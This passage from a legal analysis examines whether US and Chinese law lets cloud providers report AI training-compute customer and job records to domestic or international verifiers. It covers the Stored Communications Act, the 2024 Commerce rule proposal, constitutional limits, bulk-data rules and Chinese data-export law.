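| International inspectorate | Consent or another exception | No ban in the text |
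| Private company | Consent or another exception | No ban in the text |

### The 2018 amendment and foreign governments

A provision that Congress added in 2018 casts some doubt on the second row of the table. Section 2702(c)(7) lets a provider give customer records to a foreign government in response to an order that falls under an executive agreement with the United States, provided the Attorney General has first certified to Congress that the agreement meets statutory conditions. If providers could already give records to any foreign government that asked, Congress would not have needed to permit it under these conditions. US courts try to avoid readings that make part of a statute redundant, so a tenant who sued would probably start with this argument.

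The ban covers only disclosure to a US governmental entity, so a provider that sends records to the French or Chinese government does not need an exception. Section 2702(c)(6) has been redundant from the start, because it permits disclosures that the Act never prohibited. So a court could hardly insist that every exception must permit something that would otherwise be banned.

Even on the literal reading, section 2702(c)(7) gives providers protection that they did not have before the 2018 amendment, whether or not the disclosure was already lawful. Under section 2707(e)(3), a provider that decides in good faith that section 2702(c)(7) permits a disclosure has a complete defence to any civil or criminal action, under the Act or any other law. This defence does not extend to disclosures under section 2702(c)(6).

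The drafting history also supports the literal reading. The Act originally did not define "governmental entity", and one of its emergency provisions referred to a "Federal, State, or local governmental entity". According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress added the definition in 2006 and struck out those words in the same law. Congress evidently meant the new definition to replace them.

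The word "person" in section 2702(c)(6) raises a smaller difficulty. The Act takes its definition from federal wiretapping law, which lists individuals, partnerships, associations, companies and trusts, along with US and state officials, but not foreign states. A court might therefore conclude that the exception does not cover disclosure to a foreign government. Even so, the ban would not apply, because it covers only disclosure to a "governmental entity", and a foreign government is not one under the Act.

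Large US providers have for years given foreign police basic subscriber details on request, without a US court order. To get content, foreign police have generally had to go through the US government. The practice of sharing subscriber details supports the literal reading, but those disclosures answer individual requests about suspected crimes. No US court appears to have ruled on a standing arrangement that sends a foreign government a report on every large customer.

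The literal reading is probably right, but it has a consequence that Congress is unlikely to have intended. The Act binds providers, so an inspectorate could forward a declaration to the US government without breaking the Act. US agencies already buy personal data from commercial brokers when they would need legal process to demand the same data from a phone company, and critics call this the data-broker loophole. A declaration regime could create a similar loophole through an inspectorate in The Hague or Vienna. But if the provider knew that every declaration would reach the Commerce Department, a court might find that it had knowingly, if indirectly, divulged the records to a US agency.

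The literal reading lets a provider disclose only records, such as a monthly total of chip-hours. If a court decided that second-by-second chip readings revealed the substance of the customer's data, the readings would count as content, and the provider could not send them to anyone without the customer's consent or another exception.

### The 2024 attempt at reporting to Washington

The US government once came close to requiring such declarations. In January 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, proposed a rule for companies that rent out computing infrastructure. The rule combined two presidential orders. Donald Trump's order of January 2021 called for identity checks on foreign customers, to stop hackers from renting American servers under false names. Joe Biden's order of October 2023 added reports on foreign customers who trained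 large AI models.

The proposed rule, reproduced in full in AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), would have required a US provider to report a covered transaction within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would have had 15 days to report to the US provider, which would have had to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Commerce could then have asked follow-up questions, which the provider would have had 15 days to answer.

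The rule had no numerical threshold. It required a report whenever a transaction "could result" in the training of a large model with capabilities that someone might use in malicious cyber activity, and Commerce was to set the technical conditions later. Customers were exempt if they and all their beneficial owners were US persons.

It is unclear whether the rule would have covered our example. The Paris company is a foreign customer, but its contract is with an Irish subsidiary, and the definition of a US person included American companies' foreign branches but did not mention subsidiaries. The Irish company might have counted as a foreign reseller if it had an account with its parent. The rule would clearly have applied if the Paris company had rented the same chips in Virginia directly from the Seattle company and the model had met Commerce's technical conditions.

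Most of the fields in the proposal match those in our declaration. The Act already lets US agencies obtain such information, by a process that depends on the field. A subpoena is enough for a fixed list of basic subscriber details. For anything else, an agency normally needs a warrant or a court order, and a judge may issue the order only if specific facts suggest that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation.

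| Field | In the 2024 proposal | Process a US agency needs without consent |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant name and registration | Name, address and country of incorporation | Subpoena for the name and address |
| Beneficial owners | Yes, including the ultimate owner | Probably a court order |
| Contact person | Email address and telephone number | Subpoena for the name and number, if the engineer is the subscriber |
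| Payment details | Yes | Subpoena |
| IP addresses | Yes, with the time of every login | Subpoena or court order (disputed) |
| Chips | The main type of AI accelerator | Perhaps a subpoena, as a "type of service" |
| Hours | Expected start and end dates | Perhaps a subpoena, as session times or length of service |
| Site | No | Probably a court order |
| Estimated computation | Yes | Probably a court order |

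A routine declaration could not meet the test for a court order, because most large training runs are neither criminal nor under investigation. A subpoena is easier to obtain, but the Act requires it to come from a grand jury, a trial or an agency authorised by statute to issue one, and a general rule that every provider must report every large job is not a subpoena.

The proposal also called for providers to describe the customer's training practices, how it protected its finished models, and any security breaches in the previous four years that had exposed those models. Our declaration leaves out these details, which providers seldom know.

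### The critics' case

Six days before the comment period closed, Salgado and Litt (2024) pointed out in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem* that the rule's definition of a cloud provider closely matched the Act's definition of a remote computing service. The rule would therefore require providers to report information that the Act forbade them to disclose, and neither an executive order nor a regulation can override a statute.

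Commerce had based the rule on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which gives the president wide powers over foreign transactions, including the power to demand reports, once he has declared a national emergency. The government could therefore argue that a statute authorised the disclosures. Salgado and Litt answered that a general law does not override a later and more specific one. Congress had written exceptions into the Stored Communications Act, but none for an emergency declared by the president.

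Their argument seems stronger, because the exceptions Congress wrote are very specific. One lets an agency investigating fraud obtain, by written request, the name and address of a customer engaged in telemarketing. Another lets providers send customer records to a national child-protection centre along with the reports of child sexual abuse material that a separate statute requires them to file. This is the Act's nearest equivalent to a standing duty to report customers, and Congress passed both the duty and the exception.

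Comments from outside government mostly agreed. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, supported the rule's aim but argued that complying would force providers to violate the Act (CDT 2024). It saw no problem under the Act with requiring providers to collect and keep customer records. It asked Commerce to drop the reporting duty or limit it to companies the Act doesn't cover. If Commerce did neither, CDT wanted it to explain in detail why the duty was lawful.

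CDT also rejected the emergency exception because it requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The statute is slightly looser than that, because Congress deleted the word "immediate" in 2006, but the provider must still believe that the emergency requires disclosure without delay. A provider that discovered a dangerous training run about to finish might be able to alert the authorities, but it could not use the exception to file monthly reports on customers who have done nothing alarming.

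BSA (2024), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft, IBM and Oracle, compared each field in the proposal with the Act. It considered names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses to be basic subscriber information, which requires at least a subpoena. CDT thought the login records might need a court order. BSA added that details of the training run could be content if they revealed the meaning of a customer's communications, and the government would then need a warrant. It also noted that the Act's exceptions are broader for non-content records than for content, because a provider may give non-content records to any person other than a governmental entity.

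SIIA (2024), another industry association, made the same objection and also argued that continuously logging customers' IP addresses would break the federal pen register law. That law requires a court order to use a "pen register", a device or process that logs the addresses with which someone communicates. This argument looks weaker than the first, because the law has exceptions for running and protecting a service, and providers already keep login records for those purposes. It would be stronger against logs that a provider kept only because the government wanted them.

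In its *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024), the Global Network Initiative found that the proposed rule directly conflicts with the Act and that Commerce had not explained how it would resolve the conflict. The computer industry association CCIA (2024) and ten other groups were more cautious, asking the government to clarify "if and how" the rule and the Act interact. They also wanted Commerce to split the rule in two and take more time over the AI part.

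The industry groups had a commercial interest in defeating the rule, which they expected to drive foreign customers to foreign providers. But the objection also came from Litt, formerly the top lawyer at the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, and from CDT, which doesn't sell cloud services. It also rests on the wording of the statute, which anyone can check.

Commerce could have argued that customers consented to disclosure if they went ahead after being notified of it, since the proposal required providers to have a procedure for notifying them. It could also have required providers to ask for explicit consent. The discussion of privacy in the proposal, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), mentions neither option. In response to earlier comments about the GDPR and Californian privacy law, the bureau wrote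 that it had tried to respect national and international obligations, because either the law did not protect the information or an exemption applied, but it did not name the exemption.

### What happened to the rule

Commerce does not appear to have published a final rule or a response to the objection. In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's order, which was the basis for the AI reports, but left his own 2021 order on identity checks in place. AGORA lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, so the legal question never reached a court.

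In September 2024, the department proposed another rule, under which US companies would have filed quarterly reports on their own plans to train AI models or acquire large computing clusters, according to Winston & Strawn's *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024). This approach almost entirely avoids the Stored Communications Act, because the Act restricts what a provider discloses about its customers and leaves developers free to describe their own work. In April, BSA had suggested that foreign customers likewise report their own computing to the US government, with the provider only checking that they had done so. BSA also wanted developers to report to their home governments, which would share information with one another.

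In November 2026 Commerce turned to export controls, requiring a supplier of advanced chips to get a licence if it knows that a data centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance" (the measure of chip speed in US export rules), or roughly 760 H100s. Suppliers must ask foreign data centres whether they have such customers, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign.

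Our example uses about 13 times that much computing power, but the rule would not require a licence for it, because the tenant is French. A data centre tells a chip supplier about its customers, and the Stored Communications Act does not prevent this because the supplier is a private company. The Act could become an obstacle if a cloud provider had to name a customer in its own licence application to Commerce. That customer would presumably consent, since without the licence it would get no chips.

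The new rule's legal basis is also uncertain. Commerce had previously advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its export regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes the rule as an apparent expansion of the department's authority, and notes that the department had earlier supported a bill to give it such powers.

### Which clusters serve "the public"?

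All of this assumes that the provider offers its service to the public. The Act does not define "to the public." In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), an engineering company had given a contractor's staff accounts on its internal email system and later disclosed their messages to a newspaper. The contractor sued under the Act, and a federal court in Illinois ruled against it because the company had provided email to people it was working with, not to the community at large.

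A provider that rents H100s to anyone who signs up and pays serves the public in this sense, even though few customers can afford 10,000 of them. The same should be true of a provider that leases bare-metal servers, which are whole physical machines rather than shares of them. The Act does not distinguish bare-metal from shared machines, and a bare-metal provider still supplies processing over a network. The provider could argue that it leases equipment and the tenant does the processing, but that argument seems weak if the provider owns, powers and maintains the machines. The 2024 proposal explicitly covered bare-metal servers.

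Colocation is different because the tenant owns the chips and rents only space, power and cooling from a landlord. The landlord doesn't store or process data, so it is probably not a remote computing service. It could still fall under the Act if it also sells internet connections to the public, because the ban on giving records to US agencies covers communication services too. The 2024 proposal also left the landlord out. In one of its examples, a company trains a model on equipment in another company's building, and the company training the model has to report.

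A cluster that a data-centre company builds for a single AI developer, under a negotiated contract, looks more like the private email system in the Illinois case. If a court agreed, the Act would not stop the operator from reporting its tenant to the US government without legal process or consent. Nor would it protect the tenant's code and models. A company such as Microsoft, which sells cloud services to the public and also runs dedicated clusters for large customers, is harder to classify, because the result would depend on whether a court looked at the whole company or the particular service.

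The largest jobs may therefore be the easiest to declare to the US government, because they tend to run on dedicated clusters or on the developer's own hardware, where the Act has no customer to protect.

### What a mistake would cost

A customer or anyone else harmed by a knowing or intentional violation can sue the provider under section 2707. The court can order the provider to stop, and it can award the claimant's actual losses, any profit the provider made from the violation, and legal fees. A successful claimant receives at least $1,000, and a wilful violation can also lead to punitive damages. The claimant has two years to sue after they discovered the disclosure or could reasonably have discovered it.

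Damages of $1,000 for disclosing one engineer's name would be trivial to a cloud provider. The Paris company could claim far more if the disclosure let a rival learn its release plans, but it would have to prove the loss. An injunction would disrupt a verification system most, because one tenant's lawsuit could stop the provider's reports on that tenant and encourage others to sue.

The penalties for ignoring the Commerce rule would have been much heavier. The maximum civil penalty was $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever was greater. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 21.6 million chip-hours in our example would cost about $43 million, so the penalty could have reached about $86 million. Wilful violations carried up to 20 years in prison. Most providers would almost certainly have complied with the rule and risked liability under the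 Act.

Providers would then have needed the good-faith defence, which protects a provider that relied in good faith on a court order, a grand jury subpoena, or a legislative or statutory authorisation. A Commerce regulation is none of these, though a provider could argue that the 1977 emergency powers law behind it was a statutory authorisation. That argument would be awkward for a company whose trade association had told Commerce that the rule appeared to violate the Act.

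A provider that reported directly to a foreign verifier would have less protection if a court rejected the literal reading of the Act. Unless an executive agreement covered the disclosure, an honest mistake about the meaning of "governmental entity" would not by itself be a defence. The risk is modest because the text supports the provider's position, but a cautious legal department would still want a statute before the provider started sending regular reports.

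### The two routes in our example

The Stored Communications Act does not appear to prevent the Seattle parent from sending all nine fields straight to a verifier in London, Beijing or Vienna. It also does not require the parent to cooperate, and the personal data that came from Ireland remain subject to the GDPR's transfer rules. If the Irish subsidiary sent the records from Ireland instead, the Act probably wouldn't apply, since US courts presume that federal statutes govern only conduct within the United States unless Congress indicates otherwise.

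On the filtered route, the result depends on which country's national authority receives the report. With the chips in Ireland, the Seattle parent could report to the Irish authority, because it is not a governmental entity under the Act. If the same tenant used chips in Virginia, the report would go to the American authority, and the parent would need the tenant's consent or legal process before reporting even the tenant's name.

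The GDPR makes it hard for a company to send personal data directly to a foreign verifier, but it is less restrictive when an EU national authority handles the exchange. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider report directly to a foreign verifier but not to the US national authority. An agreement that required every country to report through its national authority would therefore need either a change in US law or the consent of every customer whose job the United States had to declare.

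Consent is easier to obtain under the Act than under the GDPR, because the Act requires only the "lawful consent of the customer or subscriber". The Paris company can consent as the customer. The engineer opened the account in their own name and may be the subscriber, so the provider would be wise to ask both. It would not need separate permission from each beneficial owner. Providers might write the consent into their terms of service.

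A tenant that refused could still file the declaration itself, as BSA suggested, and the provider could withhold the chips until it saw a receipt. The verifier would then know only what the tenant chose to report and could not check it against the provider's billing data.

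## What do the US Constitution and US national-security data rules add?

Congress could amend the Stored Communications Act to let providers report their customers to the US national authority, but a statute cannot override the Constitution. A treaty cannot override it either, according to the Supreme Court's main opinion in *Reid v. Covert* (1957).

The Constitution restrains government, so it rarely applies when a provider volunteers a declaration. If US law requires the declaration, the First and Fourth Amendments apply to that requirement, whether the report goes to the US government, a foreign government or an international body. The First Amendment protects freedom of speech, including the freedom to stay silent, and the Fourth forbids unreasonable searches and seizures.

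### Can the tenant object?

A demand for information counts as a search if it intrudes on a reasonable expectation of privacy. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose that expectation when they voluntarily give information to someone else. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a depositor has no protectable Fourth Amendment interest in the bank's records of their account, according to the official summary reproduced by Tax Notes. Three years later, the Court applied the doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dials.

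*Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a student article in a Harvard law journal, applies these cases to cloud computing. Lu expects the Fourth Amendment not to protect records such as a tenant's computing purchases and usage logs, because the provider uses them for routine business. Several appeals courts have also found no reasonable expectation of privacy in IP addresses. If Lu is right, the Paris company probably has no Fourth Amendment objection to any of the nine fields in our declaration.

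Lu reaches the opposite conclusion about the tenant's encrypted code, training data and models. Courts have protected the contents of locked briefcases because the owners took steps to hide what was inside, and a tenant who encrypts its files has arguably done the same. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption is more like writing a letter in a foreign language, which the police may translate if they lawfully hold it. His critics reply that an encryption key exists to keep other people out, unlike a language, which anyone can learn. Courts had not settled the point for cloud storage when Lu wrote.

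The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) has since strengthened Lu's argument about content. Police looking for a robber had obtained Google's records of the phones near a credit union, and the Court held 6–3 that this was a search. Five justices compared location histories to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) treats this reasoning as the groundwork for protecting a broad range of personal data in the cloud. The same reasoning could plausibly cover a company's code and models.

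The job record fits this reasoning less well. The provider creates it to run its business and send invoices, much as a bank creates its records, and the Court left the banking and telephone cases in place. In his dissent, Justice Alito warned that the majority's logic might extend to a person's Amazon purchases, and a bill for 10,000 chips also records a purchase. But a company's computing bill reveals little about anyone's private life. Even Google search records, which reveal a great deal, are not always protected. Fallon, a lawyer at Robinson+Cole, notes that Pennsylvania's highest court generally refused to protect them in a decision that predates *Chatrie*.

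Login records are the field most at risk. A list of every IP address the engineer logged in from over 90 days could show when they were at home, at the office or travelling. The *Chatrie* majority refused to make the result depend on how much data the government takes, so sending only a short extract would not help if courts protected this category. Declaring only the country of each login would avoid most of the problem.

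The Paris company faces a further difficulty because it is foreign. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico from a search by American agents, partly because he had no significant voluntary connection with the United States. That decision does not settle the question here, since the parent company's copies are in Seattle and the tenant chose to deal with an American group, but an American tenant would still have a stronger claim.

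### Can the provider object?

The provider can object even if its customer cannot, because the Fourth Amendment also protects the provider's customer records as its own business papers. Courts have considered this right in three cases about customer records and reached different results.

In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), banks and depositors challenged regulations under the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 that required banks to report cash transactions over $10,000 to the tax authorities, whether or not they suspected the customer of wrongdoing. The Supreme Court upheld the requirement. Writing for the majority, Justice Rehnquist reasoned that the banks were parties to the transactions, that the reports covered only abnormally large sums, and that the banks already had much of the information or would have collected it anyway.

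The government could require a bank to collect customer details it did not need, as long as the list was specific and limited. This would help a regime that required providers to collect the names of beneficial owners. The Court also upheld a separate requirement to report money crossing the border, relying partly on Congress's broad power over foreign commerce.

However, two of the six justices in the majority added that significantly extending the reporting duty would raise difficult constitutional questions. The Court also declined to rule on the depositors' Fourth Amendment challenge to the $10,000 reports, because none of them claimed to have made a cash transaction large enough to report. *Miller* largely settled that Fourth Amendment question two years later.

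In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), by contrast, the Supreme Court struck down a police power to inspect hotel records. A Los Angeles ordinance made hotels record their guests' names, addresses and number plates, keep the records for 90 days, and show them to any police officer who asked. If a hotel owner refused, the police could arrest them on the spot. The Court struck down the inspection power because the ordinance gave owners no pre-compliance review, which is a chance to put an objection to a neutral decision-maker before facing a penalty. The Court considered this review a minimal requirement, which the police could have met by issuing a subpoena that the hotel could challenge.

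New York City then passed an ordinance much closer to a declaration regime. From February 2019, it would have required Airbnb and its competitor HomeAway to report monthly on every short-term rental in the city. Each report would have included the host's name, address, telephone number and email, the nights rented, the fees, and details of the account that received the money. Airbnb alone had handled more than 700,000 bookings there in 2016.

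In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of N.Y.* (Engelmayer, 2019), a federal judge in Manhattan temporarily blocked the ordinance before it took effect. He accepted that the platforms had their own privacy interest in these records, because confidentiality protects them from competitors and reassures their customers. He called the scale of the demand "breathtaking" and objected that the city wanted records of every host indefinitely, without any reason to suspect them. The ordinance also lacked pre-compliance review and any meaningful limit on how the city could share the data. Data Protection Report (2019) notes that the ruling rested on the companies' privacy rights, not their users'. The parties settled in 2020, and a narrower ordinance with quarterly reports replaced the original.

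The platforms' claim under the Stored Communications Act was less successful. The ordinance required the platforms to obtain hosts' consent, but let them do so by notifying hosts that continued use of the site counted as consent. Engelmayer declined at that stage to find this consent invalid. His view gives some support to a declaration regime that relies on consent in the terms of service.

### Which case is closest to our example?

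The declaration in our example most resembles the bank reports. The provider is a party to a sale worth about $43 million, already holds most of the required information, and would report only unusually large jobs. The tenant is also foreign, so the government could rely on its power over foreign commerce.

The resemblance is imperfect because the bank regulations exempted established customers whose large cash transactions were normal for their line of business. Training large models is normal business for an AI developer, but a declaration regime that exempted developers would defeat its purpose.

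The comparison also depends on the threshold. At $2 per chip-hour, a job of 10^24 operations costs about $1.4 million, and few customers spend that much on one job. A job of 10^22 operations costs about $14,000. If providers had to name every customer who ran a job at least that large, they would send the government details of many ordinary businesses every month, and a court might treat the regime like the one in *Airbnb*.

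Engelmayer's ruling was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, so other courts need not follow it, but they must follow *Patel*. A US statute should therefore let a provider challenge a demand before penalties begin to accrue. This would put little burden on a verifier, because a judge would get involved only when a provider objected. Congress took a similar approach in its 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires the government to get a warrant if a plant's owner refuses to let inspectors in.

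The government seems unlikely to avoid pre-compliance review by arguing that cloud computing is a closely regulated industry, whose members should expect inspections. The Supreme Court has recognised only four such industries (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards) and refused to add hotels, which governments have licensed and inspected for much longer than data centres.

Sending the records abroad would make it harder to show that the demand is reasonable. Engelmayer was concerned that a city agency could pass hosts' data to other offices or release it to the public. A judge would probably worry more about a foreign intelligence service obtaining the records, so the statute should limit who may receive them and how recipients may use them.

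### When reporting turns into searching

Most of the fields in our declaration come from records that the provider already keeps. A law that made the provider search the tenant's data for new information could raise a Fourth Amendment problem. A private company that searches mainly to help the government can become the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment then applies as if the police had carried out the search.

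Lu bases this distinction on cases about child sexual abuse material. Federal law requires online services to report such material when they find it but does not require them to look for it. Several appeals courts have held that services that scan voluntarily are not government agents. Lu thinks the Commerce proposal would also have passed the constitutional test, because it required providers to report training runs they knew about but not to monitor their customers. A duty to inspect training data or break into a sealed computing area probably would not pass.

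A duty to analyse detailed chip readings falls in between. Providers already take some of these readings for their own purposes, but it would be harder to argue that running a classifier on them only to tell a verifier whether a job is training also serves those purposes. Providers could say they wanted to enforce their acceptable-use rules, and courts have accepted similar explanations from Facebook and Microsoft. But Lu doubts that courts would accept this explanation for monitoring that began only after a new law required it.

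### Reporting facts and giving opinions

A provider could also argue that compulsory reporting forces it to speak. *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertising, set a lenient test for some disclosure rules. The government may require a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement is not unjustified or unduly burdensome. Lu expects names, payment details, IP addresses and the time and quantity of computing to meet this test.

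Requiring a provider to judge whether a model is dangerous is harder to defend. The provider would have to decide what the model is for, which uses count as malicious and whether the model could carry them out, often without being able to see the model. Lu therefore expects a court to apply a stricter test.

The federal appeals court that covers Washington, where our provider has its headquarters, had already taken a similar view of another reporting duty. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) concerned a California law that made online companies report to the state on how their services might harm children. The court found that this duty probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to give an opinion on potential harm. A provider could make the same objection if it had to report whether the Paris company's model was dangerous.

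Estimated computation is the only one of our nine fields that involves much judgement, because the provider may have to assume a utilisation rate. If a law fixed the rate and the number format, the provider would only have to do arithmetic. If the verifier wanted to know the purpose of the job, the provider could make a factual report of what the tenant had told it, without vouching for the tenant's answer.

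Lu thinks a duty to write software that breaks the tenant's encryption would be even more vulnerable. US courts treat some computer code as speech, and the provider would be writing code that contradicted its own privacy promises. Some scholars reply that encryption code is purely functional and expresses nothing. The FBI's 2016 demand that Apple unlock a dead attacker's iPhone could have tested the point, but the FBI got into the phone by other means before a court ruled (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*).

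Reporting only facts has a drawback. Lu acknowledges that regulators must choose between what is easy to measure and what is most closely related to the risk.

### The rule on bulk data and countries of concern

Unlike the constitutional limits, the Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data (28 CFR Part 202) depends on which country receives the declaration. Since April 2025 it has restricted transactions that give "countries of concern", including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, access to large quantities of personal data about Americans. The rule also covers companies and people with specified ties to those countries.

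The thresholds count the data involved in covered transactions between one US company and one recipient over 12 months.

| Data about US persons | The rule applies above | Would our declaration contain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Human genomic data | 100 people | No |
| Other biological "omic" data | 1,000 people | No |
| Biometric identifiers | 1,000 people | No |
| Location to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 devices | Not unless it tracked people's devices |
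| Personal health data | 10,000 people | No |
| Personal financial data | 10,000 people | Yes, if an individual's card paid the bill |
| Covered personal identifiers | 100,000 people | Yes, if it linked a name to an IP address |

A name that appears only with an address, telephone number or email is not a covered identifier, but a name linked to a passport number or an IP address is. Replacing names with codes would not take the data outside the rule, which also covers pseudonymised and encrypted data. The French engineer's data is not covered unless the engineer is also a US person, such as a citizen or permanent resident. Company names, chip-hours and data-centre sites fall outside the rule because they do not relate to an individual.

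Tenant records would probably stay well below these thresholds. If a provider declared 1,000 American tenants in a year and named five people at each, the declarations would cover 5,000 people, half the threshold for financial data and a twentieth of the threshold for identifiers. The provider would need to declare more than 20,000 such tenants to exceed the identifier threshold.

The rule might not apply even above those numbers, because it covers commercial dealings. It bans "data brokerage", which means selling data, licensing access to it or similar commercial transactions, and it restricts access through vendor, employment and investment agreements. A provider that files a compulsory report without payment does none of these things. Whether the rule applies would be less clear if the provider sent declarations in return for permission to do business in China.

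A treaty would remove most of the remaining doubt. Section 202.507 exempts transactions to the extent that federal law, or an international agreement to which the United States is a party, requires or authorises them. Its examples include existing agreements with China on customs and taxation. An AI agreement would qualify only if it provided for the transfer of the records, and a political statement in favour of transparency would be a weak basis. A separate exemption for official US government business should cover what the national authority sends on the filtered route.

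### What if the verifier has Chinese staff?

An inspectorate in Vienna would not become a "covered person" under the rule just because it employed Chinese citizens. An inspector would be covered if they worked for the Chinese government, perhaps on secondment, or lived mainly in China. An inspectorate with its principal place of business in Beijing would also be covered. The rule is harder to apply to a body that the United States and China run jointly, because it depends on whether a country of concern owns at least half of an entity, and countries do not usually own international organisations.

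Even if the inspectorate were not a covered person, a US company selling it bulk data would have to forbid it by contract from reselling the data to a country of concern or a covered person. This requirement would not apply to an unpaid declaration, for the same reason that the ban on data brokerage would not. A treaty could still forbid the inspectorate from passing on the records, since its Chinese staff might otherwise give them to the Chinese government.

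The rule does little to stop a cloud provider from disclosing a list of ten American engineers with access to an advanced model, because the list is far too short to count as bulk data. This kind of disclosure might worry a security official most, since the list would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act of 2024 has no minimum number of people, but it applies only to data brokers, which provide other people's data in return for something of value. A cloud provider that received nothing for its declarations would not be acting as a data broker.

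### Do export controls cover job records?

US export controls restrict technical information as well as goods. The Commerce Department's regulations define "technology" as information necessary for activities such as developing, producing or using an item. A job record stating that a customer used 10,000 H100s for 90 days would not help anyone build or operate the chips, so it is almost certainly not controlled. The record also contains no model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so it would not fall under the control that Commerce introduced in January 2025 on the weights of some advanced models. Commerce announced four months later that it would withdraw that rule.

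The risk is greater when a verifier asks follow-up questions. An inspector checking whether a cluster could perform as declared might want a detailed design for connecting its thousands of advanced chips, and that design could be controlled technology. The inspector's nationality then matters more than under the bulk-data rule, because Commerce treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to that person's country. An engineer in Virginia who explained a controlled design to a Chinese inspector might therefore need an export licence for China, even if the inspector worked for an international body.

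Secrecy law can also cover a record that contains no technical information. If a US intelligence agency had rented the cluster, its identity as the tenant might be classified, and an employee of the provider who knowingly revealed it to a foreign government could be committing a crime.

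## Can a provider in China send customer and job records abroad?

Unlike the US rule on bulk data, Chinese law can cover chip counts and a short list of names. A provider in China would probably need its government's approval before sending our declaration to a foreign verifier.

Suppose the AI company in our example is in Hangzhou instead of Paris and rents its chips from a Chinese cloud provider with a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The provider wants to send all nine fields to an inspectorate in Vienna.

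A provider in China has to comply with two kinds of rules when it sends records abroad. Export rules apply whoever the recipient is, and they depend on the type of data and the number of people it describes. Recipient rules require official approval before anyone gives data stored in China to a foreign judicial or law-enforcement body.

### The people named in the declaration

China's main privacy statute, the *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China* (translated by Creemers and Webster, 2021), defines personal information much as the GDPR does, so both cover the same fields of our declaration.

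Article 38 gives the provider three main ways to send this information abroad. It can pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates data and the internet. It can instead obtain a certificate from a specialised body or sign the CAC's standard contract with the recipient.

In March 2024 the CAC exempted many smaller transfers from all three. The thresholds are based on the number of people whose information a company has sent abroad since 1 January of the current year (*Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, translated by Hao, 2024).

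| Personal information sent abroad this year | What the provider needs |
|---|---|
| Up to 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | None of the three |
| 100,000 to 1 million people, nothing sensitive | Standard contract or certificate |
| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certificate |
| More than 1 million people, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | Security assessment |

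If each declaration named five people, the provider could declare 20,000 tenants a year without passing the first threshold, provided its other business didn't use up the allowance.

Even a small export of sensitive information requires a certificate or a standard contract. The statute lists financial accounts as sensitive, so this requirement would apply to a declaration that included the engineer's own card number. A verifier would be reluctant to sign the standard contract, because it is subject to Chinese law and requires the recipient to accept the CAC's supervision. The provider could avoid the problem by leaving out the card number.

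The largest providers may not get the allowance. Chinese regulators designate some companies as operators of critical information infrastructure because the country depends on their networks, and a cloud company that hosts banks and government offices is a plausible candidate. These operators need a security assessment before they send any personal information abroad, even one engineer's name, unless another exemption applies, such as an emergency that threatens someone's life.

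Even an exempt provider must tell the people whose information it sends who will receive it and why. Article 39 also requires each person's separate consent, though Article 13 suggests that a provider acting under a statutory duty may not need it. A Chinese law that required declarations would therefore help, as an implementing law would in Europe. A State Council regulation in force since January 2025 also lists performing a statutory duty as a ground for sending personal information abroad. A treaty could go further, because Article 38 allows transfers under the conditions of a treaty that China has joined.

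### Are records of large clusters "important data"?

The tenant's company name and the details of the job are not personal information, and ordinary business data can generally leave China without any of these procedures. The main exception in the export rules is "important data", meaning data that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if leaked or misused. Exporting any amount of important data requires a security assessment.

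Under the 2024 provisions, a company does not have to submit data for assessment as important data unless a government department or region has notified the company, or announced publicly, that the data are important. The Hangzhou company can therefore probably send its job record abroad under the export rules until a regulator decides otherwise.

A regulator would have good reasons to classify these records as important data. Under a national standard on data classification, in force since October 2024, one sign that data are important is that they bear on China's scientific strength or international competitiveness. The record of one commercial training run might not qualify, but a foreign government could use a monthly list of every run above 10^24 operations, with the sites, to estimate how much computing power Chinese developers have and where it is. Chinese regulators would very likely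 classify such a list as important once providers began to export it.

After classification, the provider could still export the records, but only with the CAC's approval. An assessment stays valid for three years, and the provider can apply to extend it, so one approval might cover a long series of routine declarations.

Under the National People's Congress's *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), a provider that exported important data without an assessment could be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) and lose its business licence. The law sets stricter rules for "core data", which concerns matters such as national security and the main supports of the economy. A national inventory of AI clusters might conceivably count as core data.

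### Is the verifier a law-enforcement body?

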